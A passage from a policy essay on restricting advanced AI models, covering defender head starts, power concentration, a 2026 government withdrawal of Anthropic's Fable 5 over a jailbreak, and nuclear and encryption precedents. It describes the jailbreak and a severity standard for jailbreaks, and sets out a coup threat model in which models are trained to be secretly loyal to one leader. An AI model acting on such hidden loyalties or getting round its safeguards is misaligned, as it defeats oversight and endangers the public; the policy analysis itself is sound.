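Giving defenders a model is only one way to use a head start. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out a way to look for the others. They trace a path from the development of a capability, through its spread and harmful use, to a first harm and then to wider consequences. Withholding a model acts on the early steps. What they call adaptation acts on the later ones, taking the spread of the capability as given:

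- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive. A government might improve its ability to track and prosecute hackers across borders.
- Defence stops a harmful use from succeeding. A water company might find and fix flaws in its control system before anyone attacks it.
- Remedy limits the consequences of an attack that succeeds. A hospital with backup power can keep treating patients when hackers take down the grid, and a city that has rehearsed restarting the grid will get it back sooner.

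Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle. People work out how a capability could cause harm, compare possible responses, then put some in place and measure whether they worked. The last step often takes the longest. They point out that it took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood.

They work through an example on cyberattacks but not on pathogens, though the method applies to both. For a biological attack, checking orders for synthetic DNA is avoidance, because it makes a dangerous agent harder to produce. Clean indoor air is defence, because it can prevent the first infections, and vaccines and treatments are mostly remedy. The table sorts such measures by roughly how long they take.

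| Time before attackers get the capability | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Patch the most exposed systems, disconnect services nobody needs, require a second proof of identity at login | Warn hospitals and DNA suppliers, check what masks and drugs are in stock |
| Months to a year | Scan and repair widely used software, pay maintainers, practise restoring systems from backups | Require suppliers to screen DNA orders, test wastewater for new pathogens, build up stocks of masks |
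| Several years | Replace equipment that nobody can update | Improve air filtering in public buildings, develop vaccines and the factories to make them quickly |

The AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models match closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months. If that is right, a hospital can't replace all its old scanners during the head start, but it can put them on a separate network and keep good backups. Anthropic's May report similarly recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logs, because these measures help even when a patch comes late.

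In biology, most useful measures take longer than the few months of early access that defenders would get, and they don't require the model, so such access is worth much less than in software. Governments would do better to start on air filtering and monitoring well before a dangerous model exists. There is a precedent for starting early in cybersecurity. Bernardi and colleagues report that the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H funded work to harden infrastructure before models that can find software flaws became widespread.

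### How a head start fails, and what reveals it

The most common failure is probably that defenders find flaws and don't fix them. The programme can look more successful every month because the number of discoveries keeps rising, while the systems stay as exposed as before. Once the public gets the model, attackers can run the same search and find whatever flaws are left. So the figure to follow is the number of serious flaws that remain open on machines in use, by sector, along with the age of the oldest. Anthropic's dashboard counts patches as well as discoveries, but it doesn't track whether the patches have been installed on users' machines.

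A head start can also end without anyone announcing it, as Glasswing's may have when OpenAI released the comparable GPT-5.5 later in April. VulnCheck warns that other researchers using AI will find many of the flaws waiting in Anthropic's queue, and that criminals may exploit some before Anthropic reports them. The developer can measure this overlap from its own records by checking how often outsiders report flaws that its defenders had already found in secret. If that rate rises from 2% to 20%, attackers with similar tools are presumably finding those flaws too. An attacker who stole the queue wouldn't need a model to find the flaws, so the queue needs protection as strong as that for the model's weights.

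Early access can also leave gaps in coverage. If it goes mainly to large companies, their products may be well secured while small suppliers and the volunteers who maintain a widely used code library have barely started. A developer could list the software that its country's hospitals and utilities run and record what share of it has a recipient responsible for repairs. Who chooses the recipients affects the distribution of power as well as security.

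Defenders may also lose access just when they depend on it. Glasswing's members saw this risk when the June order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A refusal during an emergency has much the same effect. Both weaknesses are easy to test. A developer can run real evidence from past attacks through its safeguards, count the refusals and time how long a responder takes to get one overturned. A hospital can practise an investigation without its usual AI provider.

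Commey recommends tying release to what defenders have finished rather than to a fixed date, which would reveal none of these problems. The finished work would include tested patches, protected systems, repairs to the open-source code that others rely on, and help for organisations that couldn't manage the work alone. He would also reopen the decision if a foreign developer published comparable weights, running such a model became much cheaper, users removed its safeguards, or defenders failed to deploy the protection they had promised.

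When defenders miss their targets, extending their head start makes sense if attackers still have no substitute for the capability and repairs are speeding up. If sophisticated attackers already have a substitute, extra months of secrecy won't hold them back, though they may hold back opportunistic ones. The developer would then do more good by giving supervised access to the defenders it left out and paying for the repairs that have stalled.

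## Count the power that restriction gives to those who keep access

While a head start lasts, a few organisations have a capability nobody else has. Four months of exclusive access may bring a company little more than some new customers, but four years could leave its rivals unable to catch up, especially if each restricted model helps to build the next. Critics often use "concentration of power" for everything from higher profits to a military coup. These outcomes have different causes and need different safeguards, so a reviewer has to estimate them separately.

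### What the company gains

A restriction can protect the profits of companies that keep access in two ways. If it keeps rival products off the market, customers who need the capability have to pay whoever still sells it, and that company can spend the income on its next model. Compliance costs also fall harder on small companies. A cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 40% for one with sales of $50 million. In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, expects all regulation of frontier models to have this kind of effect. He argues that the leading laboratories help write the rules because nobody else understands the details, that each incident adds a requirement, and that nobody ever removes one.

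Gold gives no cases, but a small one occurred in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how Anthropic diverted risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model and told the user. It also diverted requests that looked like attempts at distillation, but without telling the user. AI researchers protested that this hindered open research, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the diversion visible. The safeguard had a security purpose, since distillation can copy dangerous abilities, but it also protected Anthropic from imitators, and researchers it affected by mistake couldn't have known why their results were poor.

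As long as open-weight models stay only months behind, a company can charge extra for exclusivity only briefly. These profits would last much longer if a government also banned the open-weight models.

A company that monitors its hosted model for misuse also sees its customers' work, which may include a bank's source code or a rival's plans. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which helps it find and fix ways around its safeguards. Anthropic admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this change had "real costs for us with customers". Nobody has shown that Anthropic used the data for anything else, but customers with secrets have to trust that it won't.

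Companies with access to a restricted model can also influence the rules for everyone else, because officials depend on them for the facts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of work with the US government as officials developed the approach behind the June executive order on AI security. Anthropic was also drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic hopes the work will become the basis for industry-wide rules.

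These criteria are sensible, and the first is marginal risk under another name. But by Anthropic's own account of the jailbreak that had just got it into trouble, they would have given that jailbreak a low score. That is a reason for someone else to write the standard, even if the criteria are right. Amazon's position is even more awkward, because it invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing, reported the jailbreak to the government and is now helping to write the standard. Anthropic's influence did not give it control over the government's decisions, however. Ten days after the president signed the order that Anthropic had helped to shape, the government forced the company's best models off the market.

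### Who gets defended

Whoever draws up the list for defender-first access decides whose systems are repaired first. Attackers can then target organisations left off the list, and customers have a reason to move to the ones on it. Listed organisations also have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever can remove them.

In the spring of 2026, the decision about who got access to Mythos passed partly from Anthropic to the White House. In The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, two unnamed officials said Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive the model, and officials approved it. By their account, Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access, then took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that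 it had withheld the name and said it quickly cut off the telecommunications company's access.

A government has good cause to ask who holds a tool for breaking into networks, and each extra recipient is another possible leak. But a foreign telecoms company has millions of customers to protect, and no independent body weighed their interests against the suspicion. There is no public evidence that attackers have hit an organisation because it was left off a list, but selective access has already happened, and so has removal from the list on suspicion alone.

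### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that he had postponed it by two weeks because he feared it would stifle innovation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a secret testing process, through which the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough in cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, which officials would help to select. The order expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence for releasing a model, although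 some commentary, including the Stimson Center's, treats the process as compulsory screening.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later, on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He added that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those from other companies.

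On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. According to Nolan's source, the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. At 5.21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

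The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law fits the case badly because a person who uses a hosted model never receives its weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that remote use of a model is an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

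Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. "It even bans Canadians and Brits employed at Anthropic from doing research and development," said Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

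The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations and their foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Users had been without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

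Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026) adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

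### Security reasons and alleged political ones

The administration gave two security reasons. The first was the jailbreak, which presidential adviser David Sacks said could make Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. He alleged that Amodei had called it minor and refused to fix it. The second was the spread of Mythos. Officials cited by The Spokesman-Review said the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had wanted export controls because of the unapproved recipients. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to the model.

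The evidence about the jailbreak is weak. Anthropic says the technique consisted mostly of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor, and older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find them too. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic is not neutral, but anyone with access to those models and Amazon's report could check the claim, and the government has published nothing that contradicts it. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm. The filter later added to fix the problem blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also burdens ordinary users by stopping more harmless programming requests.

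The concern about who had access to Mythos 5 is more convincing, since that model had fewer safeguards and the government had apparently lost confidence in the developer's list of users. That concern would justify demanding the users' names and suspending doubtful accounts, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian programmer lost access to Fable 5.

Those who suspect political motives point to earlier quarrels between Anthropic and the administration. The company was suing the Pentagon after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons, and it had lobbied against the administration's attempt to override state AI laws. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

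Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and some facts support him. The government lifted the controls fairly quickly. It also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to limit GPT-5.6 to partners officials had approved. None of the commitments Lutnick listed concerns military use, and he would probably have demanded one that did if the aim had been to win the argument about weapons.

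The most likely explanation seems to be that officials were really worried about Mythos and disliked Anthropic too much to give it the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders can't be certain, because the letter was private and gave no details of the threat. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. Because no such review was required, a purely political order could have been issued the same way.

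### What the government gained

An official who can stop a company's hosted product with a letter has leverage over that company, because it depends on the product for income. The company makes promises to get the product back, and other companies then comply before anyone writes to them. All of this happened in June or soon after. Anthropic promised officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing for government tests. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 as the White House had asked, although CNN's Hadas Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that it objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary order, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

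Some of those promises are good for safety. Many advocates of restriction want early testing by people who don't profit from a release. But officials got it by pressing a single company in private, and lawyers worry that they could get something worse the same way. A government that wanted a company to drop its limits on surveillance or weapons could threaten the company's main product and claim national security as the reason.

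Foreign countries are in a weaker position because they can't vote the officials out or easily sue them. If a hospital in Brazil builds its security work on an American hosted model, the US government can end that work without consulting anyone in Brazil. For nearly three weeks in June, it cut off access for the whole world, including allies. It first restored access only for American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its foreign partners. The United States isn't known to have used the threat of a cutoff to extract anything from another government. The Stimson Center expects some countries to protect themselves by turning to Chinese models, which would reduce both American leverage and the safety benefits of hosting.

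### Using exclusive AI to seize political power

The gravest possibility is that someone with AI that others lack uses it to take over a state or stay in office unlawfully. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They start from the premise that a coup has always needed many people, including soldiers who obey and officials who keep the country running. Some governments have survived because enough of these people refused at critical moments. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

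Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways this could happen. A head of state or of a company could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, even after an army or ministry adopts it. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan strategy, break into networks, design weapons or manipulate the public.

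Restrictions mostly affect the third. The developer's staff get a new model before anyone else under any release policy, and they may have versions without the safeguards that customers face. Legislators, journalists and rival firms get something similar only if the company later sells the model. Davidson and his co-authors worry particularly about AI that speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow into one that nobody can close.

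No one has attempted such a coup, and the argument depends on systems that can replace officers and administrators, not just programmers. Several companies are now within months of one another, so none has the lead a coup would require. The June case is also relevant, because a company that refuses to let an army use its model for certain purposes acts as a check on the government, somewhat like an officer who refuses an order. That check is weaker if the government can shut the company down by letter. But if no government could overrule a company, the public would have to rely on its chief executive's good character. A state with several capable suppliers, none of which it can secretly coerce, is safer than either arrangement.

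A reviewer should therefore ask how the company's own employees use the model, as well as who outside the company has access to it. A model that is too dangerous for the public is also dangerous if thirty employees can use it and nobody records what they do.

### When many holders are worse than few

The argument so far rests on the assumption that spreading a capability makes people safer from those in power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to doubt this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Most people would never do it, but among billions some would, and they would destroy cities. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually find capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely,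 unless the world gets much better at stopping individuals from using them and at getting states to act together.

Suppose that n actors hold a capability and each has a chance q per year of using it catastrophically, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If q is one in a thousand, the yearly risk is about 1% with ten holders and 63% with a thousand. Cutting the number of holders from a thousand to ten would then be worth a considerable risk that one of the ten becomes a tyrant, because ruin would otherwise be nearly certain within a few years.

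A forum essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, applies this to AI and accepts the consequences. It predicts that the American and Chinese governments will take over the leading laboratories and then prevent everyone else from building comparable systems. It argues that they would have to, because defending against every threat takes far more resources than exploiting one gap. For example, an attacker can release two pandemics at once, while defenders would have to prepare for any number. The essay also suggests that most people might live well under such a monopoly, because AI would make goods so cheap that even a few rulers who cared slightly about other people's welfare could keep everybody comfortable.

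The second part is much weaker than the first because, as a commenter on the essay replies, rulers also have an urge to dominate, and in many of them it is stronger than the urge to be kind. He argues that the powerful began to take ordinary people seriously when a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, and that people who can't threaten their rulers will lose whatever comfort they have been given. He therefore welcomes cheap weapons, which is hard to accept if one of them could cause a pandemic, because that would kill ordinary people too.

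The first part depends on how well defences work. If they stopped 99% of attacks, q would fall to one in 100,000, and a thousand holders would create the same 1% risk that ten did before. Restricting the capability to ten holders would then reduce the risk by only about one percentage point, which would justify accepting little danger of tyranny. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't support limiting AI in general to a few holders. It applies to capabilities where one successful attack is catastrophic and defenders can't do much, which might include designing new pathogens but doesn't include finding flaws in a web browser.

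The power that restriction gives to those who keep access is a stronger reason to withhold a capability from everyone than to release it to everyone. If few legitimate users need a dangerous capability, the developer can try to leave it out of the model, as researchers have done with knowledge of pathogens. If no model has the capability, nobody gains power from it. The choice is harder when vaccine researchers or network defenders need the capability, because somebody then has to have it.

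### The cost of extraordinary intervention

Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the idea of marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, make the opposing case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government procedure.

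The June letter had all three. It responded to what a jailbreak might allow, it restricted a company and its customers instead of hackers, and it went privately to one firm without a review by other departments. The executive order ten days earlier was much milder. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing when that order was still a rumour, thought voluntary tests before release could be useful if they gave defenders time.

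Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection, like Toner's, is that the controls would have to keep growing. Even to control nuclear weapons, which require scarce enriched uranium, governments have had to use inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. A government serious about limiting AI would have to restrict open-weight models, then public access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. They also call the approach brittle, because one discovery that makes training cheaper could suddenly make the controls ineffective, and the damage would be worse if people had relied on them and neglected their defences.

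They want governments to spend the effort on resilience, which covers much the same measures as what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation, from better patching to tighter checks on who buys dangerous biological materials. They say governments prefer restriction because a president can impose it alone, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. The Stimson Center notes, for example, that the June order relies on the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to help protect organisations such as rural hospitals, but the administration had proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million.

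This answers Bostrom fairly well for software, because defenders can use the same tools and a restriction offers little more than a delay of some months. For biology, it depends on whether the later steps of an attack stay difficult. If attackers will always need materials that suppliers can refuse to sell, governments can guard those materials and leave most models alone. If AI eventually removes that obstacle, resilience may fail against a single catastrophic attack, and the forum essay is right that success against ordinary pandemics wouldn't guarantee success against something stranger. There is no sign of this yet in the evidence on novices and mid-2025 models. The possibility is a reason to restrict a few biological capabilities firmly while building defences, but not to treat every strong model as a weapon.

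Kapoor and Narayanan also oppose temporary measures less than their language suggests. They accept that keeping a model from the public might help in the short run. Their warning about escalation applies most strongly to restrictions with no planned end.

### How much power open weights disperse

Publishing weights is the usual proposal for dispersing power, and it works very well for some kinds of power. Someone who runs a model on her own machines doesn't have to show her work to its developer, and the US government can't switch the model off with a letter. Downloaded models would have kept running through the June withdrawal, though none was quite as good as Fable 5.

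Open weights do much less about power that comes from computing. At the recommended minimum of 64 specialised chips each, a company with 100,000 chips could run more than 1,500 installations of Kimi K3 at once, while a hospital might manage one. One may be enough to read the logs of a single attack. But the company has an advantage of more than a thousand to one in searching all the world's software, running a vast propaganda campaign or replacing a ministry's staff, even though both have identical weights. It can also train the next model, which the hospital can't. And most people who use open-weight models will rent the hardware from cloud companies, which can receive government letters of their own.

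Gold's proposal would not avoid this problem. He wants a law that forces companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public but exempts models they use only internally. A company with a very valuable model could comply by not selling it. It would lose the sales but keep exclusive use, the kind of access that most worries Davidson and his co-authors. The law would remove the publisher's control over customers but might widen the gap in access between insiders and everyone else.

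So open weights do more to protect people from losing a capability they already have than from someone who has far more of it. Reviewers who mainly fear arbitrary withdrawal of access have a good reason to favour open weights, but those who fear a coup should look first at who controls the largest data centres and what they run there.

### Limits on gatekeepers

If somebody has to hold a restricted capability, others can limit what the holder does with it. Amodei himself called for such limits days before the June letter. According to Rozenshtein, he wrote that the government should be able to block an unacceptably dangerous model based on outside assessment, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Most of the limits that critics and supporters propose are only partly in place.

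| Limit | What existed by autumn 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent choice of recipients | Developers and officials choose together under the 2 June order | Anyone without a commercial or political stake in the choice |
| Appeals | Ordinary lawsuits | A quick decision for a defender who has been refused |
| Outside auditors | Government institutes test models; Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host outside evaluators | Checks on who gets access and on what insiders do with a model |
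| Expiry dates | A limit of 30 days on the government's early access | An end date for restrictions on everyone else |
| Shared or public control | A federal clearinghouse for software flaws; small publicly funded open models | Joint control of any leading model |

An independent panel could choose recipients by how many people depend on their systems and how poorly those systems are protected. The panel would need security clearance and a duty to explain refusals, at least to the applicant. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, so the aim is already American policy. But the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a utility that officials overlook can't use it to demand access.

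Courts are too slow to fill that gap. On 23 June, 11 days after the letter, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the export restriction, and the government lifted the restriction a week later. An appeal helps a hospital under attack only if someone decides it within hours. In a less urgent case, a few weeks might be enough if the person who decides the appeal isn't the one who refused access.

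Amodei's September promise of outside evaluators inside the company, which OpenAI matched, may be the most important of the existing limits because it puts outsiders where exclusive use would happen. To detect the dangers that Davidson and his co-authors describe, the evaluators would need records of how staff use the strongest internal models, the power to test for hidden loyalties, and permission to report to someone other than the chief executive. An evaluator who examines only whether a model is safe to sell could miss all of these dangers.

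Expiry dates would take less effort and would directly address Kapoor and Narayanan's fear of escalation. The government could make every restriction lapse after six months, roughly the present lag for cyber skills, unless officials show an independent body that attackers still lack a substitute and that defenders are using the time. The burden of proof would then fall on whoever wants to keep the power, whereas in June it fell on Anthropic, which had to satisfy officials who had never told it in writing what the danger was.

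Shared control is the hardest to arrange. Several bodies, such as a legislature, a court and an independent regulator, could have access to the same model as the executive, or the company could require two of them to approve its most dangerous uses. Every additional holder adds a risk of leaks, so a government that fears theft will resist. But three well-guarded institutions would add far less risk than the 160 or so organisations that already had Mythos by June, and shared control would be harder for one person to capture.

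## Check the estimates against earlier restrictions

The restrictions on today's AI models are too recent to show whether the people who imposed them estimated their effects correctly. The effects of restrictions on nuclear weapons, encryption, communications satellites and OpenAI's GPT-2 have had more time to appear. In each case it helps to ask what was scarce, whom the restriction stopped and for how long, who gained, and what would probably have happened without it. The last question is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened. The four cases are also not a fair sample, since people remember the restrictions that caused public arguments and may have forgotten some that quietly worked.

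### Nuclear weapons: far fewer states than people feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 having them in the 1970s. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine today.

Kennedy was relying on a secret memo from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reports that McNamara expected as many as eight more countries to have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and, by most accounts, Israel had them by then. India tested a device in 1974. South Africa later built six weapons and then dismantled them, and the other four countries never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons now, weren't among the eight.

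A lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2020) argues that Kennedy was warning of what would happen if nobody acted, so the low number of nuclear-armed countries today doesn't make him wrong. That may be true, but the same defence could be made for any failed forecast, so it needs evidence that somebody's action made the difference. An earlier Kennedy forecast counts against crediting the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003), he said during the 1960 election campaign that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Five countries had the bomb by then, and the treaty didn't exist yet.

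That treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. The scarce ingredients of a nuclear weapon are enriched uranium and plutonium, and for a while the equipment for making them was scarce too.

Gas centrifuges, which spin uranium to separate out the kind that bombs need, didn't stay scarce. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concludes that nearly every state could now make the basic 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls cover. He says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and most stopped before building a weapon.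 Those that stopped had good relations with countries that opposed proliferation, often faced no pressing threat, and may have been content to know they could build a bomb if they ever needed one.

The forecasters' main mistake was about motives. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of predictions and found that the early ones treated technology as the driving force and neglected intent. The superpowers reduced the demand for nuclear weapons with security guarantees and threats, although they also supplied some countries with material and technology. Forecasters also sometimes underestimated how soon a country would get the bomb. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

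### How much the treaty contributed

Of the 13 statistical studies of the treaty's effect listed in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The effect is hard to measure mainly because countries choose whether to join. A country that never wanted a bomb readily joins, and its decision not to build one then looks like an effect of the treaty.

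Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had seemed about as likely to ratify. By their estimate, a country outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance per year of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 1.14% for a member. If the years were independent, the chance over a decade would be about 50% outside the treaty and 11% inside it.

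That is a large effect, but it depends on how well Fuhrmann and Lupu measured each government's desire for nuclear weapons, which governments have good reason to hide. They calculated that an omitted factor would have to be quite strong to reverse the result. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) supports more general caution. Bell tested 31 supposed causes of proliferation and found that few explained the historical pattern well and even fewer improved predictions. But with so few nuclear states to study, a weak correlation doesn't prove that a cause is unimportant.

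The history of individual countries supports a moderate view. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced a weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea withdrew three years before its first test. But Iraq came close. In 1991 coalition forces found that it had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors had missed the programme, and only the war over Kuwait stopped it. Afterwards the IAEA began checking for hidden sites as well as declared ones.

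The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did reduce proliferation, mainly by making cheating easier to detect and punish. But it worked on governments that risked losing alliances and trade, and most of them didn't want nuclear weapons very badly. Extortion gangs have no alliances to protect, so anyone restricting an AI model can't count on the same restraint from them.

### Whether the treaty entrenched five powers

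The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All of them had tested a weapon before 1967. In Article VI they commit to pursuing disarmament, with no deadline, while the other members' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons takes effect immediately.

The members first agreed to the treaty for 25 years. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and countries without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make a later renewal depend on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that successive drafts at the May 2026 review conference removed or weakened several passages on disarmament, including the principle that indefinite extension doesn't mean indefinite possession. Like the previous two, the conference failed to agree on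 a final document. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran, but the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty for the draft's lack of meaningful new disarmament steps. SIPRI reports that all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals.

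The charge of entrenchment seems fair, with two qualifications. The five had their weapons before the treaty, so it gave legal status to a lead they already had. Countries without weapons also benefit when their neighbours don't have them, so a restriction can make the world safer and still entrench the powerful. In this case, the countries without weapons lost most of their leverage when they agreed to drop the treaty's end date.

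### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Plans to treat AI chips like enriched uranium rely on one real similarity. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a bomb and a leading AI model both require finite physical inputs that few actors control. They think the differences matter more. A reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium, but the same AI system might help one person find a drug and another make a nerve agent. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed, while anyone can copy published weights. AI technology is also mostly privately owned. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.

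Kemp's research suggests that nuclear control is harder than Klyman and Piliero make it sound. The same kind of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect. This further weakens the nuclear analogy as an argument for restriction, because governments have struggled to contain even a technology with a physical bottleneck.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, since even an old, crude bomb changes a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This is a good objection to controlling AI in general, but a weaker one to restricting a single dangerous ability. The ability to reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen, for example, would be much closer to binary.

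### Encryption: weak keys that stayed in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Criminals and foreign armies use it to hide their messages, and banks use it to protect their customers. In the early 1990s the US government still regulated it as a munition. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but had to weaken the versions they exported.

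Browsers and websites use RSA keys to set up a secure connection. Schneier on Security's *FREAK* (2015) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who gives the export limit for these keys as 512 bits. Exporters usually had to use 40-bit keys for the cipher that then encrypted the data, while Americans could use 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the American version had 2⁸⁸ times as many, or about 3 × 10²⁶. In 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

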